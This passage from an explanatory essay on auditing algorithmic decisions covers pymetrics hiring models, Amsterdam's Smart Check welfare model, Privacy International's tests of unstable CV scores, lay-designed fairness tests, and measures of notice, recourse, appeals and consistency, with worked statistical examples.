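
O'Sullivan had warned New York that pooling different jobs could hide this kind of gap. Sorting the positions into broad occupations doesn't solve the problem. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which narrowly passes, but 15 of the 48 positions failed before the correction. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position, and point out that New York's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

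About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. The researchers expect that they therefore undercounted the people affected, though they can't know whether those applicants fared differently. A low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, or that a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the team's summary for general readers, overstates the findings when it says the tools "increase racial bias", because the study has no record of whom the same employers would have picked without them. It also gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of their applications.

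No applicant could have discovered these gaps from her own rejection, and comparing notes with friends would hardly have helped. The researchers' test for chance divides the gap between two selection rates by its likely random variation:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. A gap counts as statistically significant when z is at least 1.96. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, z is 1.42 with 100 applicants in each group and reaches 1.96 with about 200 in each.

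An appeal probably wouldn't have exposed the gaps either. A reviewer looking at one rejected application would have found that the applicant didn't play like the client's employees, which is what the model was built to detect. No one can identify the 11,513 rejected applications that would have passed at equal rates, so no one can tell which applicants to compensate. But an employer that learns of the gaps can change the model for later applicants.

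### Rejected everywhere

Testing each position separately can't show what happens to one person across several. More than half a million people applied to more than one position that pymetrics screened. Of those who applied to four, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection.

Some people who apply for ten positions will be rejected from all of them by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers multiplied the positions' rejection rates together, which gives the probability that ten different applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, this probability would be 0.418⁴ = 3.1% for four applications and 0.418¹⁰ = 0.016%, or about one in 6,000, for ten. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate, so their baseline differs from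 these rough figures. Systemic rejection was significantly more common than their baseline for every number of applications.

One reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so someone who played badly once took that result to every client she applied to during that time. Also, 42 models served more than one company, and an applicant got the same score wherever the same model was used. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the excess must come from different models treating the same gameplay in similar ways.

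An employer can't tell from its own records whether the applicants it rejected were also rejected elsewhere. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to two employers, and each rejects 400 of them. About 160 people get two rejections if the decisions are unrelated, but 400 do if both employers use the same model. Each employer rejects 400 people either way, so its audit could report the same impact ratios. Only the vendor, or a researcher with the vendor's data, can count the people both employers rejected.

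It is harder to say how many of these rejections were undeserved, because some applicants may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models, so by pymetrics' own standards none of them was unsuitable for every job. But many of those jobs would have been in the wrong field or the wrong country. When the researchers considered only positions that similar applicants had applied to, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

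Bommasani and colleagues also compared pymetrics with a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may occur only when a single vendor does the screening. But Kline's team designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working independently would tend to reject some of the same people. Sharing a vendor probably explains part of the excess, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

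The German participant in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops had feared this kind of repeated rejection and wanted a second decision-maker with different criteria. An impact ratio can't measure whether people have that option.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than most public bodies do. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, and payments could be late during an investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces MIT Technology Review's account, more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make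 Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, points out that independent evaluations of AI systems that judge people are scarce once those systems are in real use. Journalists could evaluate Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm because the city gave them its code and ran their tests on real applicants' data, returning only totals. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, sets out the results. Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of them itself.

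The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The table compares the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
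| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants until the last row, where a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that investigators' labels put 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the "worth investigating" category. With such a difference, no model that wrongly flags anyone can be fair by every measure, because

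wrongly flagged share of the group = wrongly flagged share of those with nothing to investigate × share with nothing to investigate

For Dutch applicants this is 25.9% × 53% = 13.7%, and for non-Dutch applicants 43.9% × 40% = 17.7%. If the last term differs between the groups, the other two can't both be the same across groups. The 60% and 47% may also be unfair, since the city admitted that the labels depended partly on investigators' subjective judgement.

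The city decided to equalise the second measure in the table, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality.

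To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and facts that are more common among migrants. In the next test the gap nearly disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic. The city hadn't compared parents with other applicants. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

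In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences.

| Who did the flagging | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, though some of that gap could be chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven even if the model treated the sexes alike. The real counts may have been higher, which would make chance less likely, but the pilot was too small to determine whether chance explained the gap.

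The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the past cases used in training had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer people, but the choice of cut-off doesn't obviously explain why the bias changed direction.

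Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam had by then spent an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants. The project manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, though he and others wanted about another year to improve it. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot with such bias would have been very hard to justify. Dutch politicians had good reason to be nervous, because the national government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

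### The claimants' objection

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer facts about each applicant and to drop age, but in March 2022, long before the pilot, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm to screen every applicant was disproportionate.

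The city's bias test measured whether wrongful flags were spread evenly across groups, so a model that wrongly flags 5% of every group would do as well as one that wrongly flags 50%. The council was asking how many people should come under suspicion at all, which a better bias test could not have answered. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council who has campaigned for claimants since the 1970s, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and hadn't applied.

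De Koning thought the council would never have accepted the project, because its members feared another scandal and had strong feelings about the whole benefits system. He may be right, but people can have strong feelings about a system because they know it well. The council's position also had a weakness, since stopping the model left the caseworkers in charge, and the city's figures showed that they were biased too.

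Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists Smart Check among its examples and credits the council with "valuable input", but leaves out the call to stop. An auditor who checked only whether the city had consulted claimants would have found that it had. The city abolished the council in January 2024 because, according to the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. The city promised a new arrangement and was to consult organisations that represent claimants in the meantime.

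### What claimants could not have seen

Amsterdam found out about its caseworkers' bias only because it tested them by the same measure as the model. The bias didn't surprise Van der Vliet, who said claimants had always considered the old system discriminatory. But claimants could hardly have learned from personal experience which groups the caseworkers wrongly flagged more often. So soon after the country's childcare scandal, the obvious guess would have been migrants. A Dutch woman under investigation had no way of knowing that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly suspect Dutch people and women.

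A more recent Dutch case is an even stronger argument for group statistics, though it concerns fines and doesn't depend on AI. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that an internal analysis of the fraud unit at UWV, the national benefits agency, found that people with non-Dutch surnames got more frequent and higher fines. Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft* quotes figures from the newspaper AD showing that, in the region that includes Amsterdam, such surnames appeared on 44% of the files but 74% of the fines. Relative to the number of files, people with non-Dutch surnames got fines at 3.6 times the rate of everyone else (74/44 divided by 26/56).

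A person who was fined could appeal, but might well lose because she had broken a rule. If staff let other people off for the same thing, the injustice is in how they treated those people, which her file doesn't show. Neither a clear explanation nor a careful human review of her case would help her. Someone has to compare thousands of files. The comparison doesn't establish why the rates differ, since the files may have contained different offences, but it gives the agency a difference it has to explain. The comparison also has to reach someone who will act on it. UWV's board had the analysis from December, but the minister called for an investigation only after journalists reported it in October 2026.

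### Identical CVs, different scores

In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested whether two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, would give the same person the same result twice, which comparing groups can't reveal. The testers posed as both employer and applicant (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). They posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each wrote a plain, truthful CV for one of the roles and submitted it once to each of that role's ten advertisements. They also submitted it ten times to a single advertisement, and then repeated the first test with CVs written by ChatGPT.

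Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published in July, reports that Talenteria gave the same legal CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's CV scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving it 28% on eight of ten occasions, but it gave one ChatGPT CV both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, a tester who repeated the same scripted answers for the legal job scored from 4.9 to 6.0.

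The testers then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal CVs scored below the cutoff. The software also applied the cutoff inconsistently. It rejected two technologist CVs that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left a legal CV that scored 7 unsorted.

An audit of selection rates would miss this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women submit that same legal CV, and the software puts it above the cut-off eight times out of ten. It will typically pass 80 men and 80 women, for an impact ratio of 1.0, and reject 20 of each for no reason anyone could find in their CVs. Those 40 people would want a correct decision in their own case, or at least another look. If they knew that most runs of the software would have passed them, they would also have good grounds to contest the decision, much like the grounds Freiesleben and colleagues see when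 equally good models disagree.

Candidates almost certainly wouldn't know that their scores were unstable. A candidate normally applies once and may never see her score. If she did see a 5.5, the written summary beside it would give reasons for the score without suggesting that another run might have produced a 7. The testers found the instability only because they could submit the same CV repeatedly. Privacy International couldn't test what a rejected candidate could do about her result, and it found no information on either company's website about how to challenge a score.

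The tests show that the problem existed, but not how common it is. They covered four CVs, two jobs and the free trial versions of two products, and the testers chose the cut-off of 6 themselves. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, changed how it calculates scores, and let recruiters override them. It also said that qualified people may weigh the same CV differently. Human recruiters do vary, but Privacy International didn't have any of them score the same CVs, so it can't say whether the software varied more. Manatal didn't reply.

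Another finding from the tests, which Privacy International calls "AI favouritism", is less secure. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the human ones, even though one ChatGPT CV still had a blank template where the applicant's degree should have been. But ChatGPT was given the job advertisement and reused its wording, while the staff had only listed their education and jobs. Talenteria's explanation, that a CV closely tailored to an advertisement contains more matching terms, fits the results at least as well. A fairer comparison would have included a human-written CV tailored to the same advertisement.

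Each pymetrics model, by contrast, always gave the same gameplay the same score, so the researchers could rerun old applicants' gameplay through hundreds of models. The models would have passed Privacy International's test perfectly, but an applicant with poor results would still have carried those results from one employer to the next for 330 days.

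## How an audit could measure what affected people ask for

Outsiders discovered pymetrics' repeated rejections and Talenteria's unstable scores by measuring things that the usual audits leave out. The people these systems judge might choose to measure still other things. A few researchers have let people without AI training decide what to test or run the tests.

### Letting lay people write the tests

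In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to write fairness tests for a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. The researchers had trained the model on a public set of 1,000 German credit records, each containing 20 facts about a person. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard metrics and gave them software for choosing metrics, combining them or writing new ones. If the software couldn't express an idea, a researcher programmed it during the session. A session took about 95 minutes and produced two or three tests on average.

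| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People who wrote one |
|---|---|---|
| A standard metric, unchanged | 15 | 8 |
| Several standard metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of the model's results | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about which facts the model uses, and how | 18 | 12 |

Only two of the 15 unchanged metrics applied to a legally protected trait, one to age and one to gender. The other 13 compared people by facts such as their job. One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as other workers with good credit, a comparison that New York's audits don't make.

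Ten of the 18 rules about facts barred the model from using certain facts. One participant ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. The other eight were more elaborate. For example, one allowed age and gender in the model only if they had no influence on the result, and required credit history to count more than anything else.

Three participants arrived at the false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom the model rates as bad. It wasn't among the eight metrics. They could have derived it from one of those, "equal opportunity", which compares how often people with good credit in different groups get a good rating, but dropping the comparison between groups was their own idea. Published hiring audits don't report the false negative rate.

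No participant wrote a criterion about notice, explanations or appeals. This is weak evidence that participants didn't care about these things, because Luo and colleagues had asked them how to assess whether the AI was fair, and the software covered only the model's results and the facts it used. As in the opinion surveys, people chose from what they were shown.

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gave 26 lay people a similar credit task. The participants chose which facts to check for unfairness, matched a metric to each and set the largest gap they would accept. They too checked far more than protected traits, and they set stricter limits than experts usually do. Experts often accept a ratio of 0.8 between groups or a gap of ten percentage points. In the study with 18 people, most limits were between 0% and 20%, but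 nobody had to give up any accuracy to get a stricter limit, so these limits are weak evidence of what people would accept if they had to make that trade-off.

Both studies had people design the assessment. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 people carried one out in three workshops on search engines. They compared a simple keyword search of Wikipedia with an AI ranking that took account of meaning. For "famous doctor", the keyword search returned mostly irrelevant pages and the AI ranking returned biographies. Participants noticed that the people in those biographies were mostly dead, male and European, which a relevance score would not have shown.

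The researchers then planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for a woman called Helen Keaney. This lifted the entry from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants accepted the ranking as genuine and became suspicious only after the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. The result had some basis, since the entry seems to have listed Tylenol among brands she had advertised. But Rezk and colleagues think the AI's earlier good performance had made people less critical.

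People searching Wikipedia aren't decision subjects, but the FCA's credit experiment found something similar. People who had a detailed explanation of flawed reasoning missed the flaws. Lay participants seem better at saying what an audit should examine than at catching every fault. An auditor who relies on them to find faults should therefore plant some to learn how many they miss. The workshop participants also wanted a way to act on what they found. One said filtering the results afterwards was like "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier."

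### Seven measures

The table turns the main requests from the surveys, experiments and interviews into numbers an auditor could report.

| Measure | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Refused people who got the notice and can say how to object ÷ all refused people | A survey of a random sample of refused people |
| Faithful explanation | Explanations that hold up when the auditor changes the stated facts and reruns the model ÷ explanations tested | The letters sent, and access to the model |
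| Usable explanation | Share of planted wrong decisions that people challenge − share of correct decisions that they challenge | Test cases with known answers, and people to judge them |
| Recourse | Refused people with no feasible action that would change the result ÷ all refused people | Their files, access to the model, and a list of what people can and can't change |
| Burden of appeal | Time from refusal to final answer, hours and money spent, and share who give up | Case records, and interviews that include people who didn't appeal |
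| Correction | Wrong refusals reversed ÷ all wrong refusals | Appeal records, and a blind re-review of a random sample |
| Consistency | Files whose result changes on rescoring ÷ files rescored | Permission to submit the same file repeatedly |

### Notice and explanations

A deployer can easily count the notices it sends, but that count would include the claimant in Amnesty International's report who couldn't open official letters. Asking people whether they know how to object is better, though people the notice never reached may not answer a survey either. Suppose an auditor contacts 500 refused applicants, 300 reply, and 210 of them know how to object. That is 70% of those who replied, but the share of all 500 could be anywhere from 42% (210/500), if none of the non-responders know, to 82% (410/500), if they all do. The auditor should publish this range and follow up with some of the non-responders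 by phone or in person to narrow it.

An auditor can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it gives as the reason for the decision. If Marta's letter gives her debts as the reason, the auditor removes the debts from a copy of her file and runs the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the letter may be true but incomplete, because something else in the file was also enough for a refusal.

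It could be common for a request to stay denied after a person corrects the reason they were given. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines seven sets of fixed rules for granting or denying requests, including the eligibility rules for US federal student aid. In six of them, when a request failed for two or more reasons, correcting any single reason left it denied in at least 95% of cases. In the seventh, all the reasons involved the same fact, so correcting any one of them was always enough. These percentages count the situations the rules allow for, which may differ from those of real applicants. Still, an auditor should check both whether each stated reason is true and whether fixing all of them would change the result. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, American health insurers covered by a 2024 federal rule must give "a specific reason" when they deny a request for treatment.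 A patient who deals with that one reason could still be refused again.

A faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it, so the table includes planted errors. The score is the percentage of wrong decisions that people challenge minus the percentage of correct ones they challenge. People who challenge 90% of the wrong decisions and 60% of the correct ones score 30 points, and someone who challenges every decision scores zero. The auditor should plant several kinds of error, because false facts are much easier to spot than flawed reasoning.

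The test will probably make the deployer look better than it should, because participants know they are looking for errors. Auditors should use invented files, since sending real applicants false refusals would be cruel.

### Refusals that no action can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, proposed an audit of recourse in which a program searches, for each refused person, through the changes that person could make. It either finds the easiest change that would get her accepted or proves that none exists. The auditor can then report how many people have no way to get accepted, and how hard it is for the rest. Ustun and colleagues measure difficulty in percentiles:

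difficulty = the largest change in any one fact, measured in percentiles of the population

A difficulty of 0.20 means that the person must move at least 20 percentiles on some fact, for example from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income.

They tried this on credit-card records for 30,000 people, with nine versions of a model that differed in how strongly training pushed it to use fewer facts. The versions made errors at about the same rate, so an accuracy test would have given the lender little reason to prefer one to another. But only some versions gave every refused person a way to get accepted. In the others, the obstacle was whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can change. A lender could use recent defaults instead. The median difficulty of getting accepted also varied between versions, from 0.20 to 0.39.

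*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to more complex models by listing every profile a person could reach and running the model on each one. In its simplest example, a lender knows only whether an applicant has applied before and whether she is 60 or older. Using the most accurate possible model, the lender denies the 42 people for whom both are true, because 27 of them would default. The other 15 would repay, but none of the 42 can become younger or become a first-time applicant again, so the lender will always deny them under this model.

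The table shows the share of refused people with no feasible action, for three common types of model on three real credit datasets.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Kaggle credit data | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model is safest on every dataset. Random forests left the most people with no way to change the decision in two of the datasets and almost nobody in the third, so an auditor has to test the model in use. On the FICO data, the random forest and XGBoost models ranked borrowers equally well, so a lender could have spared many applicants a denial they couldn't change without losing accuracy.

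Kothari and colleagues also found that popular tools for generating advice often recommend impossible changes. On the FICO data, one such tool gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people the XGBoost model refused. These tools can apply simple rules, such as never lowering a person's age, but they can't handle links between facts. For example, adding two years of credit history also makes a person two years older. When the researchers applied only simple rules to the FICO data, about 99% of the people refused by the logistic regression model seemed to have a way to get accepted, but 22.2% actually had none.

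Recourse is also connected to the false negative rate. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 good borrowers in a lender's records have profiles that a refused applicant could reach. If the model wrongly refuses only 50 of the 1,000, it must accept at least ten of those 60, so she has a way to get accepted. In general, she is certain to have one if

false negative rate < share of good borrowers whose profiles she could reach

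A model that rarely rejects good borrowers therefore leaves fewer people with no way to get accepted. But a model can give everyone a way and still wrongly refuse many of them today.

The measured share of people with no recourse is a minimum, because Kothari and colleagues count only obstacles that apply to everybody. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that a change one person can manage may be impossible for another. An auditor can therefore say that at least 22% of refused applicants have no way to get accepted, but not that the other 78% have a realistic one. Kothari and colleagues' method also can't prove that someone has no recourse when facts vary continuously, unless the auditor first groups the values into bands. An audit of existing applicants can also miss people who haven't applied. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) describes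 a way to check whole ranges of possible applicants using only the model and limits for each fact.

Marta would count as a success on this measure, because she could get her loan by paying a debt she doesn't owe. Only a measure of correction would capture her problem.

### Appeals and a random re-review

An auditor should time an appeal from the day of the refusal, and report the slow cases as well as the median. If 60 out of 100 appeals take two days and 40 take two months, the median is two days, which doesn't reflect the 40 slow appeals. Case records won't show how many hours people spent finding documents, or why others gave up before filing anything, so the auditor has to ask both groups. Estimates of the hours will be rough, and people who gave up may be the hardest to reach.

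Reversal rates have the selection problem described for Medicare, since people choose which refusals to appeal. An auditor can avoid this problem by having a random sample of refusals reviewed again. Suppose a deployer issues 4,000 refusals in a year. People appeal 200 of them, and the deployer reverses 120, a reversal rate of 60%. An auditor then draws 400 of the 4,000 at random, and experienced staff decide those cases afresh without knowing the original result or whether anyone appealed. They find that 40, or 10%, were wrongly refused.

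estimated wrong refusals = 4,000 × 40/400 = 400

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 2.9 percentage points

The share of wrong refusals is therefore between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 280 to 520 people. If all 120 reversals corrected real mistakes, appeals fixed about 30% of the estimated 400 wrong refusals (23% to 43% given the margin of error), leaving an estimated 280 people wrongly refused and never given a correction. Based on the appeals alone, the share of wrong refusals could have been anywhere from about 3% to 98%.

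The auditor has to sample from all the refusals the deployer first issued, including any later overturned on appeal. If she sampled only from the 3,880 that still stood after the appeals, she would expect only about 7% to be wrong (280/3,880), and the original decisions would look more accurate than they were. She should also mix in some approvals, because reviewers who know that every file is a refusal aren't blind to the original decision.

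Even so, reviewers would probably uphold Marta's refusal, since her file shows an unpaid debt and they would have no reason to doubt it. To catch errors like hers, the auditor has to send people in the sample their records and ask whether the facts are right. This adds work and depends on people replying. But nearly everyone in the FCA's experiment could spot a false fact, so this may be the most productive question in the audit.

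### Scoring the same file again

An auditor could easily turn Privacy International's method of submitting one CV repeatedly into a measure, but the number of repeats matters. If a refused applicant's file would pass one time in ten, the chance of never seeing it pass is 59% with five repeats (0.9⁵) and 12% with 20 (0.9²⁰). The auditor can reasonably concentrate on files near the cut-off, where small changes in the score alter the result, as long as they also report a figure for files in general.

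If a model always gives the same file the same score, an auditor can retrain it with different random choices and count the people whose result changes. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement between equally good models as grounds for contesting a decision. The deployer has to supply the training data and pay for the extra models.

Consistency is no proof of accuracy. A model that always repeats Marta's refusal would get a perfect score.

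### What American insurers already publish

Some deployers are already legally required to report refusals and appeals. A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires insurers in several public programmes to post yearly figures on prior authorisation, including the shares of requests approved and refused, the share approved after appeal, and the average and median time to a first decision. The first reports, covering 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. The figures include decisions made by both people and software.

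Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, KFF found that Elevance refused 5% of standard requests and UnitedHealth 17%. Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of the refusals that people appealed, and Centene more than 90%. It's hard to tell which insurer treats patients better, because the rule requires insurers to report percentages but not the counts behind them. Centene's figure could be based on ten appeals or 10,000. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

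A refusal rate also depends on how often the insurer makes people ask. If one insurer receives 1,000 requests and refuses 5%, and another of the same size receives 250 and refuses 20%, each has refused 50. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, KFF found that insurers with quite different refusal rates refused a similar number of requests per member.

Patients who want to compare insurers first have to find the reports. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* notes that insurers' websites have no consistent place for them. KFF couldn't find CVS's figures for the federal insurance marketplace. In July 2026, CMS told insurers that a page people can't reach through ordinary navigation doesn't count as public. It also said it expects insurers to give the underlying numbers, though it still doesn't require them to.

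A rule that CMS proposed in April would. CMS (2026) lists the new figures, which include how many standard requests insurers approved after appeal and how many they still refused. Together with the number of refusals, these would let anyone calculate

share of refusals appealed = (approved after appeal + still refused after appeal) ÷ refusals

share of refusals reversed = approved after appeal ÷ refusals

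In September, CMS still described the rule as a proposal. The rule wouldn't make insurers separate the figures by type of treatment or say how long appeals take. It also wouldn't require anyone to check the refusals that patients didn't appeal, so the share of wrong refusals would remain unknown.

More detailed figures can lead to action. In 2025, Massachusetts made insurers in its private market submit figures for each type of service. It then banned prior authorisation for many services from doctors in an insurer's network, including physiotherapy and, for cancer patients, radiology. Some of these services had been among those with the most requests, and insurers had approved nearly all of those requests. Because patients no longer have to ask permission for these services, they don't need an explanation or an appeal.

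### Objections

**Deployers can manipulate reversal rates.** A deployer that wants a low rate can reject good appeals, which makes its first decisions look sound. One that wants a high rate can refuse people it should have accepted, then reverse the decision as soon as they appeal. The deployer in the re-review example could add 200 such refusals and reverse them all when those people appeal.

| | Before | After |
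|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals | 400 | 600 |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 30% | 53% |
| Wrong refusals never corrected | 280 | 280 |

The share corrected also improves, although the deployer has only made 200 people go through a pointless appeal. So an auditor shouldn't rely on that share either, and should instead publish the number of wrong refusals per 1,000 applications and the number never corrected, both taken from the random re-review. The deployer can't easily manipulate these numbers as long as it doesn't choose the sample or the reviewers.

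**Human reviewers may repeat the error.** *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe or recommend human oversight and concluded from the research that people can't reliably carry out the oversight these policies describe, partly because they rely too much on an algorithm's advice. Blind reviewers avoid this problem because they don't see the advice, but they may be biased themselves, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, and may share the prejudices of the people whose decisions were used to train the model.

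The auditor can measure how often reviewers go wrong by including cases with known answers, and then correct the estimate:

true share wrong = (share reviewers call wrong − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers detect 80% of wrong refusals but also call 5% of correct ones wrong, the 10% in the example becomes (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%, or about 267 wrong refusals instead of 400. If they detect only half of wrong refusals and never call a correct one wrong, it becomes 20%, or 800. The correction can change the estimate more than sampling error does. For some decisions, nobody has cases with known answers. Experts can agree on whether a file met an insurer's written criteria, but not always on who would have been good at a job. In hiring, a re-review can show only that competent people would have decided differently.

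**Leaving out a trait can hide bias.** Ten of the 47 lay criteria would have removed facts from the model, often gender. Ustun and colleagues trained a model without gender on German credit data and compared men and women with similar predicted risk and the same actual result. Getting accepted could still be harder for one sex than the other, because other facts in their files differ. A model without gender would satisfy those ten criteria however large that difference was.

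One participant in the study by Luo and colleagues had a better test, which required that changing a person's gender never change their rating and that men and women get good ratings equally often. A model that doesn't use gender passes the first part automatically but can fail the second. Auditors need to know people's gender to check the second part, even if the model doesn't use it. Another participant, who wanted to exclude such data, allowed that someone might collect it for "statistical reasons". Keeping it in a separate file for the auditor would respect most of what people asked for, though some may not want anyone to hold it.

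**Volunteers may not represent the people judged.** The volunteers in these studies almost certainly didn't. Luo and colleagues recruited 18 participants through a university's public postings and social media, and 12 of them had been approved for a loan. Rezk and colleagues recruited on campus and required an interest in the topic. This matters less for finding faults, since a fault is real even if only one unusual person notices it, but it is a serious problem when an auditor uses participants' answers to decide which faults to fix first.

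The deployer knows whom it refused, which gives an auditor a better source of participants than volunteers. The auditor could invite the people in the random re-review sample, pay them for their time and publish how many accepted. Payment won't fully solve the problem of refusals, because those who distrust the organisation most would probably still decline.

**A deployer can use consultation to make a system look legitimate while ignoring what people ask for.** Amsterdam's list of consultations left out its claimants' call to stop Smart Check. Green thinks human oversight gives flawed government algorithms a legitimacy they haven't earned, and a panel of claimants could do the same. The auditor can make requests harder to ignore by publishing what participants asked for, what the deployer changed and why it rejected the rest, and by letting participants write their own summary. She should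 also ask whether the deployer ought to use the system at all, which the credit studies didn't do. But these steps can't force a deployer to listen. Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in public and get approval before using it, which would give objections more weight than a consultation does.

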